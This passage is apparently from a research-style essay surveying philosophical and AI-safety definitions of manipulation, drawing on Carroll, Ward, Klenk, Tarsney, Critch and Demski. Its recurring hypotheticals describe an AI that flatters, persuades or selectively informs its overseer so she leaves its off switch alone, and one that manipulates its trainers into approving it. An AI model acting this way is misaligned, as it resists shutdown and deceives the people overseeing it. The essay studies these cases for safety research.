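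In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to act on its incentives because it had too little training or data. Conversely, a system with random settings has a tiny probability of behaving in a highly manipulative way without any incentive to. More realistically, a language model can copy manipulative behaviour from the internet text it was trained on. Incentives describe the situation in which a system learns, so we need an account of intention to tell whether a particular system is aiming at something.

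### What the AI intends

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the rough idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. He would have diverted it even if this had not affected whether that person died, so he did not intend the death. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits the one person. He would have had no reason to divert it unless it hit that person, so he intended the collision. Most people judge him more harshly in the second case.

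By the same test, the persuasive AI intends to keep the overseer from pressing the button. If its persuasion had no effect on her, it would stay silent, because silence would be worth 60 and persuasion only 57.5.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Likewise, the AI intends the overseer to leave the switch alone, because if that were certain, the AI would do at least as well by keeping quiet. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition avoids a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition, which implies that agents can intend outcomes they do not believe they can influence.

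The test separates intended outcomes from foreseen ones. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car. In the case of the pigs, the AI might tell its true stories because the listener asked for material for an essay, and merely foresee that he will care more about pigs afterwards. Or it might choose the stories to make him care more. It intends the change only in the second case, even if the stories are identical. Some legal definitions also count almost certain side effects as intended, and a stricter definition of manipulation could do the same.

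An action can also have several purposes. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, when none of these reasons would have been enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good. That set includes all three of Alice's reasons, but not the charity newsletter she receives as a result. Similarly, an AI that explains a subject partly to teach the overseer and partly to prevent a shutdown intends both outcomes if neither reason would have been enough alone.

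Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an agent to intend an outcome in this sense exactly when a path leads from the agent's choice through the outcome to its reward, which is also the condition for a control incentive. They also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. An evaluator could tell a chatbot that the overseer has already decided to leave it running, and see whether it stops arguing. This partly answers the worry that intentions can't be tested without looking inside the system.

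The behavioural version matches the original only if the agent changes its behaviour solely to gain utility and is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it would also choose the best action in altered circumstances. Real systems may not meet these conditions. A chatbot might keep arguing simply because it picked up the pattern from its training data. Carroll and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what it means for a system to plan how its behaviour will affect an objective. They also note that many definitions of intent require access to the agent's goals and its model of the world, which are often only implicit in a language model.

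The best-known causal definition of deception also includes intention. In 2023 Ward and three co-authors from the later intention paper defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the role of intention with a bluff. A defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and the attacker cannot tell which. The defender does best by always standing its ground, because the attacker attacks only when the defender retreats. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would be willing to follow the honest policy and retreat when weak. The defender therefore stands its ground to prevent an attack.

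Under such a definition, manipulation and deception can occur separately. The pig stories contain nothing false, so an AI that tells them to change the listener's values might manipulate him without deceiving him. The flood forecaster says something false but leaves the resident with a correct belief about the flood. Applying the definition requires knowing what people believe. The causal work infers this from behaviour, which can mislead, as in the imagined case of the tapped code.

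### When helpful and harmful influence have the same aim

Ward and colleagues also describe a recommendation system that earns 1 whenever a user watches something and 0 otherwise. Half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. Users watch anything that matches their taste, and they all watch addictive content. The system can match each user's taste or show everyone addictive content, and either way it earns 1 every time. Ward and colleagues call the first policy helpful and the second manipulative.

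Their own test of intention does not separate these two policies. Compare each with showing everyone comedy, which earns 0.5 on average. If users were certain to watch the comedy, that policy would be just as good, so under both of the original policies the system intends people to watch. A designer could not forbid that aim without forbidding the system to do its job. The policies do differ for a user who is not tempted by addictive content, since matching his taste would still work and the addictive content would fail. But this comparison concerns how the system gets people to watch rather than what it is aiming at.

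Well-meaning advice raises the same difficulty. Suppose an AI cares about the patients in a hospital and truthfully warns the overseer that switching it off will cut their power. The AI would not need to warn her if she were certain to leave it on. On this definition, an agent intends whatever steps serve its goal, so the AI intends her decision as well as the patients' safety. If every intended change of mind counted as manipulation, the warning would count too.

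One could instead ask why the AI is aiming for a particular decision. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of recommending a slot machine that supposedly pays extra jackpots because of a fault. The recommendation is counsel if the speaker believes that playing is a good idea, and manipulation if he knows that the listener will run out of money before the jackpot. The speaker wants the listener to play in both cases, but only in the first does he think playing will be good for the listener. The distinction is plausible, but it requires the AI to know what is good for the person, which Armstrong's simple definition was meant to avoid.

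### The objection from explanation

Byrnes considers a stricter version of the aim-based view, in which the AI provides relevant information but is indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. He thinks this version fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but he argues from four premises that it would make the AI useless for the work that matters most.

1. The most important job for advanced AI is to discover and explain truths that matter, especially about making AI safe.
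2. Nobody can successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer way to put the point.
3. This effort is a form of optimisation, and its target is what the listener will believe.
4. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so the target is also related to what the listener will want.

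Byrnes concludes that an AI with no concern for what we end up believing would be incomprehensible and unhelpful. He would prefer something like a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps trying to correct people.

The scoring example supports the second premise. The causally indifferent AI let the overseer lose her backup because a warning could have helped only by changing her decision. An encyclopedia explains things without caring about anyone, but its writers cared, and it cannot notice when a reader has misunderstood. For a discovery that no human yet understands, the AI would have to do the writers' work itself.

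Another commenter points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants his listeners to understand. He and the disagreeable nerd have the same aim, and differ only in whether what they say is true. So an adviser needs to care whether its listeners understand, but that isn't enough to make its advice good.

The fourth premise is weaker than the others. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can foresee an effect without intending it. For example, a teacher who explains how vaccines work may know that some pupils will then want one, even if she didn't choose her words to make them want it. Byrnes's argument works against an AI that is indifferent to everything people believe, but it does not show that the AI must also care what they decide. Still, to reward the AI for what people believe and ignore what they decide, designers would have to separate the two in the diagram, and Carroll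 and colleagues observe that it is hard to draw a clean boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs.

One reply in the discussion relies on this separation. It proposes that the AI optimise for people fully understanding its evidence and arguments, but not for the conclusion they reach. If people understood an argument that an AI system was dangerous and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to get around the prejudice. In the diagram, this adds a variable for understanding between the message and the decision. The designers reward the AI for people's understanding, but not for anything that happens further along the path.

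This would restore the AI's reason to warn the overseer about her backup. It would also give the AI no reason to trick her, unless tricking her improved her score for understanding. But the AI could still sway her as a side effect. Suppose it knows ten true considerations that bear on a shutdown, and she has time for three. The AI gains nothing by picking the three that favour leaving it on, but it will pick them if they are the easiest to explain, and she will then lean towards leaving it on. The designers could ask for a balanced selection, but they would have to define what counts as balanced.

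Understanding is also easier to separate from agreement in some subjects than in others. Someone who fully follows a valid proof will normally accept the result, so an AI that aims at understanding is in effect aiming at agreement. This is harmless, since a valid proof from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. But people can fully understand an argument about how much animals matter and still disagree with it. For arguments like this, designers need a measure of understanding that does not count agreement as evidence and that the AI cannot satisfy by coaching people to give the right answers.

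One commenter proposes instead that AI be allowed only short-sighted influence, mostly on questions that people have asked. An AI helping a company write the rules for its future models could explain the relevant considerations, but could not choose its explanations based on which rules they would lead the staff to adopt. The commenter admits that this restriction would reduce quality somewhat, but expects that answering people's questions well would still achieve a great deal.

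Short-sightedness does remove one important opportunity for manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues note, a recommendation system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but it might do so over many. If the designers score each answer only on how well the person understands it at the time, the AI has no reason to make her easier to influence next week. But the persuasive AI in the example needed only one conversation with its overseer, so the designers must also be careful about what they reward within a single answer. And a rule that let the AI only answer questions would again prevent it from warning about the backup, because the overseer did not know to ask.

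The commenter therefore allows some exceptions. The AI could sometimes act on the later consequences of what people believe, provided that it did so openly, without optimising hard, and ideally with arguments a human could understand. If it thought the company was about to adopt bad rules, it should leave a note explaining why, instead of slanting its account of the options. The AI would then be aiming at a decision, but this would be acceptable because of how it pursued that aim.

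## Defining manipulation by the manner of influence

An AI that leaves the company an open note is trying to change a decision, but it states its view, gives its reasons and lets the staff judge them. Many philosophers think this way of influencing people is what distinguishes counsel from manipulation. They see manipulation as a particular way of influencing people, whatever its aim or result.

Manipulation is usually contrasted with two other kinds of influence. *Rational persuasion* offers a person reasons, and *coercion* leaves her no acceptable choice but to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a man called Irving who has failed to change a woman's plans by reasoning with her. He might exaggerate the merits of his own plan, nag her, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her judgment until she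 relies on his. People often call such tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

One answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. The best example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message viewers never notice makes them want a particular drink. But none of Irving's tactics works like this. The woman hears what he says and thinks about it, so on a strict reading of "bypass", he doesn't manipulate her at all.

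A looser reading counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation, which includes too much. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the employer little evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day. Few people would call either manipulative. One could reply that emotions can be reasonable responses, so the pictures do appeal to reason. But then we need to know which emotional appeals are reasonable, which is close to the original question.

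A second account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or excessive attention to something unimportant. On this account, deception is one form of manipulation. The classic example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion.

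Philosophers disagree about whether influencers must believe that the state of mind they induce is faulty, or whether it must actually be faulty. A sincere conspiracy theorist manipulates his listeners only on the second view. Evaluators applying the first view to an AI must find out what the system believes, while those applying the second must know the truth about whatever it was discussing, including which emotions are appropriate.

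Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. They know what he wants and believe nothing false. This case supports a third account, on which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Similarly, a doctor might make clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her.

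Defining manipulation as pressure also leaves out cases like Iago's, who drops a handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicion but does not pressure him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as only one kind of manipulation. Defining manipulation as trickery *or* pressure would cover both kinds but would not explain what they have in common. It would also give little guidance about a new tactic that resembled neither, which an AI system searching for ways to influence people might find.

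The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. The victim of trickery adopts a faulty state of mind, and the victim of pressure acts against their better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this account of pressure is convincing. The teenager's parents might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, in which case they have made no mistake.

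Whichever account is right, an AI cannot avoid all non-rational influence. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept it when they hear the survival rate. Some people argue that because the surgeon has to choose one description, choosing it deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. A chatbot likewise has to mention some consideration first, but choosing the order for its effect may still be manipulative.

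### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried to work out what was affecting their decisions. The definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are normally open. It also suits online services, whose users rarely know why they see one thing rather than another.

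Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be completely open. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the companies want her money. She tries to ignore the ads but still begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks that the marketing manipulates her, and that its success despite her knowledge makes it seem worse. He also notes that influence can go unnoticed without being manipulative, as when a nurse assists in an operation on a patient.

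Klenk's other main argument is that if manipulation has to be hidden, an act that the target notices cannot be manipulation. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues would think. On this view, whether he manipulates her depends on how alert she is, or even on luck. Klenk adds that this could make victims seem at fault for not noticing, and could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

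Susser and his co-authors accept part of this, since they say that someone who fails to hide his influence has only attempted manipulation. That is a natural way to describe a single sale, but it is less helpful to a developer testing a chatbot. The developer needs to detect even failed attempts, because an alert tester may see through a trick that will work on the next thousand users.

### Careless influence

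Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if

a) M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and

b) M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under this definition, people manipulate someone when they try to influence her without caring whether they reveal reasons to her. A salesman may be sure that a car suits the buyer and still manipulate her if he would use any method that got her to sign. The definition covers nagging, guilt trips and hidden tricks, as well as the advertisements that Zaire saw.

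Klenk's definition is also more demanding than it first appears, because the words alone don't determine whether an influence is careless. Suppose an AI wants its overseer to leave it on. It can explain truthfully that a hospital depends on it, which works 70% of the time, or it can flatter her, which works 60% of the time. An AI that cares only about success will give the explanation. If flattery worked 80% of the time, it would flatter her instead. On Klenk's definition, it is manipulating her in both cases, even though in the first she hears only an accurate reason. An evaluator who read that conversation would find nothing wrong with it. To detect the carelessness, the evaluator would have to vary which method works better and see whether the AI switches.

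This suggests that developers can easily produce carelessness by accident. If they reward a system only for clicks or approval, the reward doesn't depend on whether its messages give people reasons. Unless something else in its training prevents it, the system will use underhand methods whenever they work best, even without seeking them out.

Klenk does not assume that manipulation is wrong. On this definition, parents who coax a small child into a coat without explaining the weather are manipulating him, and Klenk suspects such influence is often permissible. Anyone who wants to forbid manipulation would therefore also need to explain when carelessness is objectionable.

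The definition also has a gap, because it mentions only reasons *for* what the manipulator wants. Suppose the AI that knows ten true considerations about a shutdown always takes care to explain the three that favour leaving it on, and conceals the other seven. The definition does not cover this AI, because it does care about revealing reasons for the decision it prefers. Carroll and colleagues give a human example of the same tactic, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. To cover such cases, the second clause would have to include reasons on both sides.

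### Four elements of manipulation by AI

Carroll and colleagues examine how ideas like these could apply to AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They identify four elements that a definition could use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They describe ways to measure each one and find difficulties with all of them.

A video service rewarded for engagement, for example, has an incentive to start people on a long series that they later feel they have to finish because of the time they have already spent. Causal diagrams can reveal such an incentive only if the designers choose the right variables, and an AI may not divide the world into beliefs, preferences and decisions as people do. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence someone's mind, even though it has that effect.

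One possible test of *intent* is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it adapts in a way that maintains its influence over people. There is no agreement on how much adaptation is enough to show intent. But a definition without intent would include accidents. A recommendation system that shows articles at random in order to learn might happen to influence someone covertly and harmfully, and it seems too strict to call this manipulation.

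*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Researchers could ask people what they noticed, but people can be wrong about this, and asking whether an AI changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for instance by having them predict what it will do, but even designers do not fully understand complex models. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of, which could be how the system chooses its outputs, how its developers trained it, or that an AI is involved at all.

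Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that manipulation probably requires covertness. They argue that a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while one who knows about it and does not agree has been coerced. Zaire's case is a problem for this argument. She knows about the advertisements and does not welcome them, but she remains free not to have children. The advertisements therefore do not coerce her in the sense Carroll and colleagues report, which is to reduce someone's acceptable choices to one. If they wrong her, they do so in some other way, most obviously by manipulating her.

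*Harm* matters because preventing it is a main reason to define manipulation. Carroll and colleagues cite the proposal that an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. This resembles non-obstruction, except that it ignores how she would have fared with other goals. Researchers need a baseline to apply it, which for a recommendation system might be random articles, the newest articles, a competitor's system or no service at all. Someone must also judge which changes in people are bad, and this will be controversial for political opinions.

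Requiring harm would also exclude some influence that many people find objectionable. More people register as organ donors when a form signs them up unless they opt out, partly because changing a default takes effort. The default may do them no harm, but some would argue that it still replaces their own deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people keep arguing about whether such nudges are manipulative even after they learn that the nudges are beneficial. The shop that gave every customer blue shoes and a generous gift raises the same issue.

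Some researchers have avoided judgments about harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that by this definition, a tutoring program that chooses maths exercises to improve students' beliefs about maths would be manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't do this.

### Whether a machine needs intentions to manipulate

Several of these accounts assume that a manipulator has intentions, which makes them hard to apply to simple software. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and page layouts and keeps those that make people more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could easily end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

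One could insist that manipulation requires intention and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, or one could drop the requirement. According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably dislike both options. Some philosophers say instead that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence only resembles manipulation. Others blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent this influence.

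Even among people, manipulation may not require conscious intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but she is plausibly manipulating them.

Dropping intention completely also causes problems. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a case in which another person triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. This influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person has not manipulated him. The philosophers who present the case still hope to develop a definition that excludes it without referring to intentions.

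A promising way to distinguish Daniel's case from the algorithm is to ask why the influence occurs. The algorithm shows people a notification *because* similar notifications changed their behaviour before, whereas the effect on Daniel was not why his acquaintance behaved as he did. This difference also matters in practice, because a system that selects its methods by their effects will keep using them and will find new ones when the old ones stop working, whether or not we say that it has intentions.

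Another approach separates manipulative action from its effect on the victim. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Technology can make injustice possible, so it can leave people manipulated without acting manipulatively itself. This removes the need to attribute a mind to the machine, but it requires an account of injustice.

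### A boundary around the mind

Some AI safety researchers have looked for a definition that uses only causes and probabilities. They compare a person to a living cell, whose membrane lets it control what enters. A person takes in the world through her senses and then decides what to make of it. Influence that reaches her in any other way would violate her boundary. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* claims that people whose mental boundary is intact are not being manipulated.

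Andrew Critch sets out the mathematics in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the world at each moment into four parts: the interior of the organism, its actions, its perceptions, and the environment. Actions and perceptions together form the boundary. They are a *Markov blanket* if they separate the interior from the environment statistically, so that all influence between the two passes through them. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, or *infiltration*, as

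infiltration = total or average over time of I(interior and actions at t + 1 ; environment at t | interior, actions and perceptions at t)

Here I is again mutual information, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula measures how much information the environment adds about what a person will think and do next, once her present state and everything she perceives are known.

Suppose an AI picks at random whether the overseer should press the off switch or leave it alone. If it then sends her a message, the message is one of her perceptions. Knowing what the AI picked wouldn't help someone who already knew her perceptions and state of mind predict her decision, so infiltration is 0. If the AI could instead produce the decision it had picked by stimulating her brain directly, her perceptions would contain no information about that decision, and infiltration would be 1 bit.

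The proposal is attractive because nobody needs to know what the overseer wants in order to respect her boundary. But the measure depends on variation in the environment. If the AI always stimulated her brain to leave the switch alone, its choice would be constant and carry no information, so infiltration would fall back to 0. The AI that sold everyone blue shoes had a similar effect on shared information.

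The researcher known as davidad suggests a version that avoids this in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. He starts with a simplified model in which the world affects a person only through her senses. An action pierces her boundary if it makes this model's predictions of her worse compared with those of the best model that allows for other causal routes. Brain stimulation would pierce it even if the stimulation never varied.

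Neither version distinguishes good speech from bad. A lie, a flattering remark and a sound argument all reach the overseer through her eyes or ears, and all three produce zero infiltration. Davidad accepts that neither ordinary speech nor exploiting someone's existing habits pierces the boundary. Only something outside the normal range would count, such as a noise that damages the brain or an unprecedentedly powerful stimulus. He calls advertising a weak point of the approach and says the approach needs further criteria to deal with extremely persuasive AI. One option he mentions is forbidding superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, which would also prevent them from explaining anything.

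Another idea in Critch's framework might help. He describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens by following its own decision rule, so material crosses the boundary without violating it. Perhaps speech is likewise acceptable when it works through the listener's own way of making decisions. But Critch's decision rule only describes how an organism behaves, and he stresses that a rule can be accurate without being good. A gullible overseer's rule may be to trust anyone who praises her, and flattery works through that rule. Non-obstruction also allows for gullible people, but it compares their payoffs, so it can register the harm flattery does them.

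The biological comparison has the same problem. Cells often admit viruses through the same kind of process that lets in useful substances. One commenter observes that it is hard to explain why a virus violates the boundary and a nutrient does not without mentioning what is good for the cell. Moving the boundary further in, so that it separates what a person hears from what her reasoning accepts, would require specifying which mental processes belong to her reasoning and which bypass it. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason already faced that difficulty.

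### The three test cases

The shoes, switch and pigs cases give different results under these accounts, mostly because their descriptions omit how the AI carried out its task.

| Manipulation is … | Everyone buys blue shoes | The overseer leaves the switch alone | The listener cares more about pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses reason (strict reading) | Only if shoppers never weigh the choice | No, if she considers what the AI tells her | No, if he thinks about the stories |
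| Trickery | Yes, if the AI oversells the blue pair | Yes, if it misleads her or frightens her without cause | Only if he now cares more than he should |
| Pressure | Yes, if it nags | Yes, if it nags or makes her feel guilty | No, if he can stop listening at no cost |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if shoppers cannot easily notice the steering | Yes, if she cannot easily tell how it is swaying her | No, if he can tell that the stories are meant to move him |
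| Careless influence | Yes, if it would use any method that sold blue | Yes, if it would use any method that kept it on | Yes, if it chose the stories only for their effect |
| Influence across the mental boundary | No | No | No |

More detail about the conversation would settle most of these entries, but not the trickery entry for the pig case. The stories are true, and the listener may know exactly why the AI is telling them. Whether the stories distorted his feelings or corrected them depends on how much the suffering of pigs matters. Two people who disagree about that could watch the whole conversation, agree on everything the AI did, and still disagree about whether it tricked him.

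## Defining manipulation by what the person would endorse

The two people who watched the pig conversation disagreed because each judged the listener's feelings by their own view of how much pigs matter. They might still agree about what the listener would think if he knew more and had time to reflect. Several researchers therefore define manipulation as influence that moves people away from what they would accept under better conditions, unlike counsel, which moves them towards it. The researchers disagree mainly about which conditions count as better.

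### Long reflection

The most demanding standard is ideal reflection, which Byrnes describes as what a person would work out alone, given infinite time and good circumstances for thinking. An AI that tells someone the shop is closed easily meets this standard, since an idealised version of that person would know that too. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, an older proposal for what AI should aim at, is similarly based on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

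Byrnes considers the standard worth exploring but has several doubts. A person with infinite time might go mad, in which case someone has to decide when the reflection should stop. Even without that problem, he wonders what fraction of people would end up with true beliefs. He also suspects that an AI guided by what people would conclude after so much reflection would not be corrigible now. If an overseer reaches for the off switch and the AI predicts that her idealised copy would not press it, the standard would justify the AI in opposing her. He also has no idea how to train a system to care about anything so abstract.

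Reflection may also have no single result. Suppose the listener gives pigs a weight of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. He would settle at 7 if he began his reflection by visiting farms, but at 1 if he began with the livelihoods of farming families, because what he learns first affects how he interprets what he learns later. The AI's stories raise him to 4, which is closer to 7 but further from 1. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suspects that people are generally bundles of contradictory desires with no coherent extrapolation.

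### Tarsney's test

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, chooses a standard modest enough that researchers could put real people in the required conditions and see what happens. He calls these conditions *semi-ideal*. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or choice if

1. someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to it, and
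2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The person need not draw the right conclusions from this material or even reason well. Tarsney then defines two kinds of misleading statement, where a statement can be an output of any length.

- It is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
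- It is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

Endorsing something here means approving of it as appropriate to one's actual circumstances. This matters because a well-informed person sometimes has different reasons to act than an ignorant one. An overseer who had read every inspection record would not need a second opinion before deciding about the switch, but she might well advise her actual, uninformed self to get one.

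For beliefs, distance is fairly easy to measure. Suppose a resident thinks the chance of a flood is 10% and would put it at 30% in semi-ideal conditions. A message that leaves him at 20% brings him closer. One that leaves him at 60% is deceptive, since it moves him from 20 percentage points away to 30. Tarsney suggests that a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence could handle more complicated questions. The choice of measure can matter in borderline cases. A message that moved the resident to 50% would leave him just as far from 30% in percentage points, but it would reduce the divergence between his estimate and the one he would endorse from 0.22 bits to 0.12.

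For choices, Tarsney compares what a person would choose with and without the AI's message. If the overseer would have pressed the switch without the message, then the message is manipulative when it tends to make her choose something that, in semi-ideal conditions, she would regard as worse for her actual situation than pressing it.

Applying the test doesn't require knowing what the AI believes or intends, and the test covers true statements that mislead. The AI that explained only the three considerations in favour of leaving it on did not meet Klenk's definition of careless influence, but it fails Tarsney's test if hearing all ten considerations would have persuaded the overseer to press the switch. Like Klenk, Tarsney does not require the influence to be hidden.

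Tarsney also deliberately avoids measuring people against the truth or against what is really good for them. An AI designed to produce rational beliefs might hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that people correctly conclude that vaccines are safe. One designed to promote health might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. He thinks we should not allow AI to treat people this way for the foreseeable future, because developers or regulators would decide which beliefs and values it promoted.

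This choice has the awkward consequence that accurate reassurance can count as deceptive. Semi-ideal conditions do not guarantee good reasoning, so someone who read everything available about vaccines might become more afraid of them. If an AI accurately reassures him, it moves him away from the belief he would endorse after that reading. Tarsney can reply that any standard that avoids this result has to let somebody else decide what the man ought to believe.

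The test also ignores the method of influence. Suppose a hospital really does depend on the AI, and the overseer would leave the AI on if she knew. The AI says nothing about the hospital and flatters her until she leaves it on. By this test, the flattery did not manipulate her into that choice, because she would have made the same choice after informed reflection. Tarsney accepts this, saying that he focuses on outcome while some other definitions focus on process. The flattery may also have given her a false belief about her own judgment, which the test might count as manipulation, but only if an evaluator thinks to ask about it.

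The shop with the gift shows that the word "tends" is ambiguous. Without the AI, a customer who likes red would have chosen a red pair worth 1 to her 80% of the time and a pair worth nothing 20% of the time. With the AI, she always gets blue shoes and a gift, worth 0.9 together. Most of the time she ends up with something she would regard as slightly worse than what she would have chosen, but on average she gains 0.1. The AI therefore manipulated her if "tends" means "in most cases", but not if it means "on average".

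Evaluators would test a system directly by comparing the beliefs and choices people start with, those they hold after using it, and those they endorse in conditions close to semi-ideal. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. He therefore proposes *defensive systems*, AI systems trained on the results of a limited number of careful human inquiries. They would flag misleading statements and add the missing context, which should bring users closer to semi-ideal conditions.

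But "all available information" has no set order, so this definition may also have trouble with the listener who could settle at 7 or 1. Evaluators could show the material to many people in random order and average the results. They would then be choosing how to combine conflicting judgments, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When to trust a later self

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, approaches the problem by looking at how people change their minds. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he says that Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects she would adopt them once she learned what they were. She does not need to know them beforehand. For example, a novice cannot predict a chess grandmaster's next move, but would gladly copy it in an identical game.

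The philosopher Bas van Fraassen applied this idea to a person's own future opinions. His *reflection principle* says that people should endorse what they will later believe:

P_now(X, given that P_later(X) = r) = r

Here P_now(X) is the probability a person now gives to X, and P_later(X) is the probability she will give it later. Her present belief should equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold. Suppose the overseer will read an inspection report tomorrow, and thinks it equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% sure that the AI is safe. Today she should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% sure. If she were 80% sure, she would expect the report to lower her confidence on average, so she should lower it now.

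Now suppose that, instead of reading a report, she will spend the evening talking to an AI so persuasive that she will end up 95% sure it is safe, whether or not it is. According to the principle, she should already be 95% sure. But she sensibly stays at 60%, because her future confidence is no evidence that the AI is safe. The gap shows that she doesn't trust this way of changing her mind. If she expected the AI to show her a sound proof of its safety, there would be no gap, because she would be confident as soon as she knew that such a proof existed.

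The principle has exceptions. People forget things, so nobody should defer to their self a year from now about what they had for lunch yesterday. They also get drunk, exhausted or deceived. Demski calls a process of revising opinions *legitimate* if the principle holds for it. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he applies the same idea to desires. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change in their desires as legitimate. He thinks they would avoid a manipulative AI for the same reason.

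Demski expects that building an AI to maximise people's endorsement would fail, because an AI that searched for whatever people would endorse most would probably find a flaw in how they decide what to endorse. He uses "legitimacy" to mean what people *should* endorse, and their actual endorsement is only evidence of it.

Demski sees a similar danger in an AI that endorses all its own future beliefs, including those that people will train into it. Such an AI would be obedient in one respect, because if it predicted on Tuesday that its trainers would decide on Wednesday that it should already have shut down, it would shut down on Tuesday. But it might also manipulate the trainers into approving of the manipulation, and then treat their approval as proof that it had acted correctly. He proposes that the AI trust feedback only to the extent that it judges the feedback legitimate, and feedback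 obtained by manipulation would not count as legitimate.

This is circular as a definition of manipulation, because the AI must already be able to recognize manipulation to judge whether feedback is legitimate. Demski does not offer it as a definition. He calls "legitimacy" a convenient term rather than a deep one, and leaves open the question "What counts as manipulating a human?" He lists dozens of features that can make reasoning trustworthy, for example that it rests on few, widely accepted assumptions, that it has survived attempts to disprove it, or that nobody aimed it at a particular conclusion. He expects the full list to be as complicated as human values, and wants AI systems to keep learning it in collaboration with people.

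He also admits that an AI that learned to avoid most forms of manipulation but missed a few could cause a catastrophe. He hopes to show that an approximately legitimate AI would correct its remaining errors instead of multiplying them. One respondent doubts this because a person can hold conflicting ideas of what is legitimate, and following different ones can lead to results that each would reject.

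### Learning from a slow process

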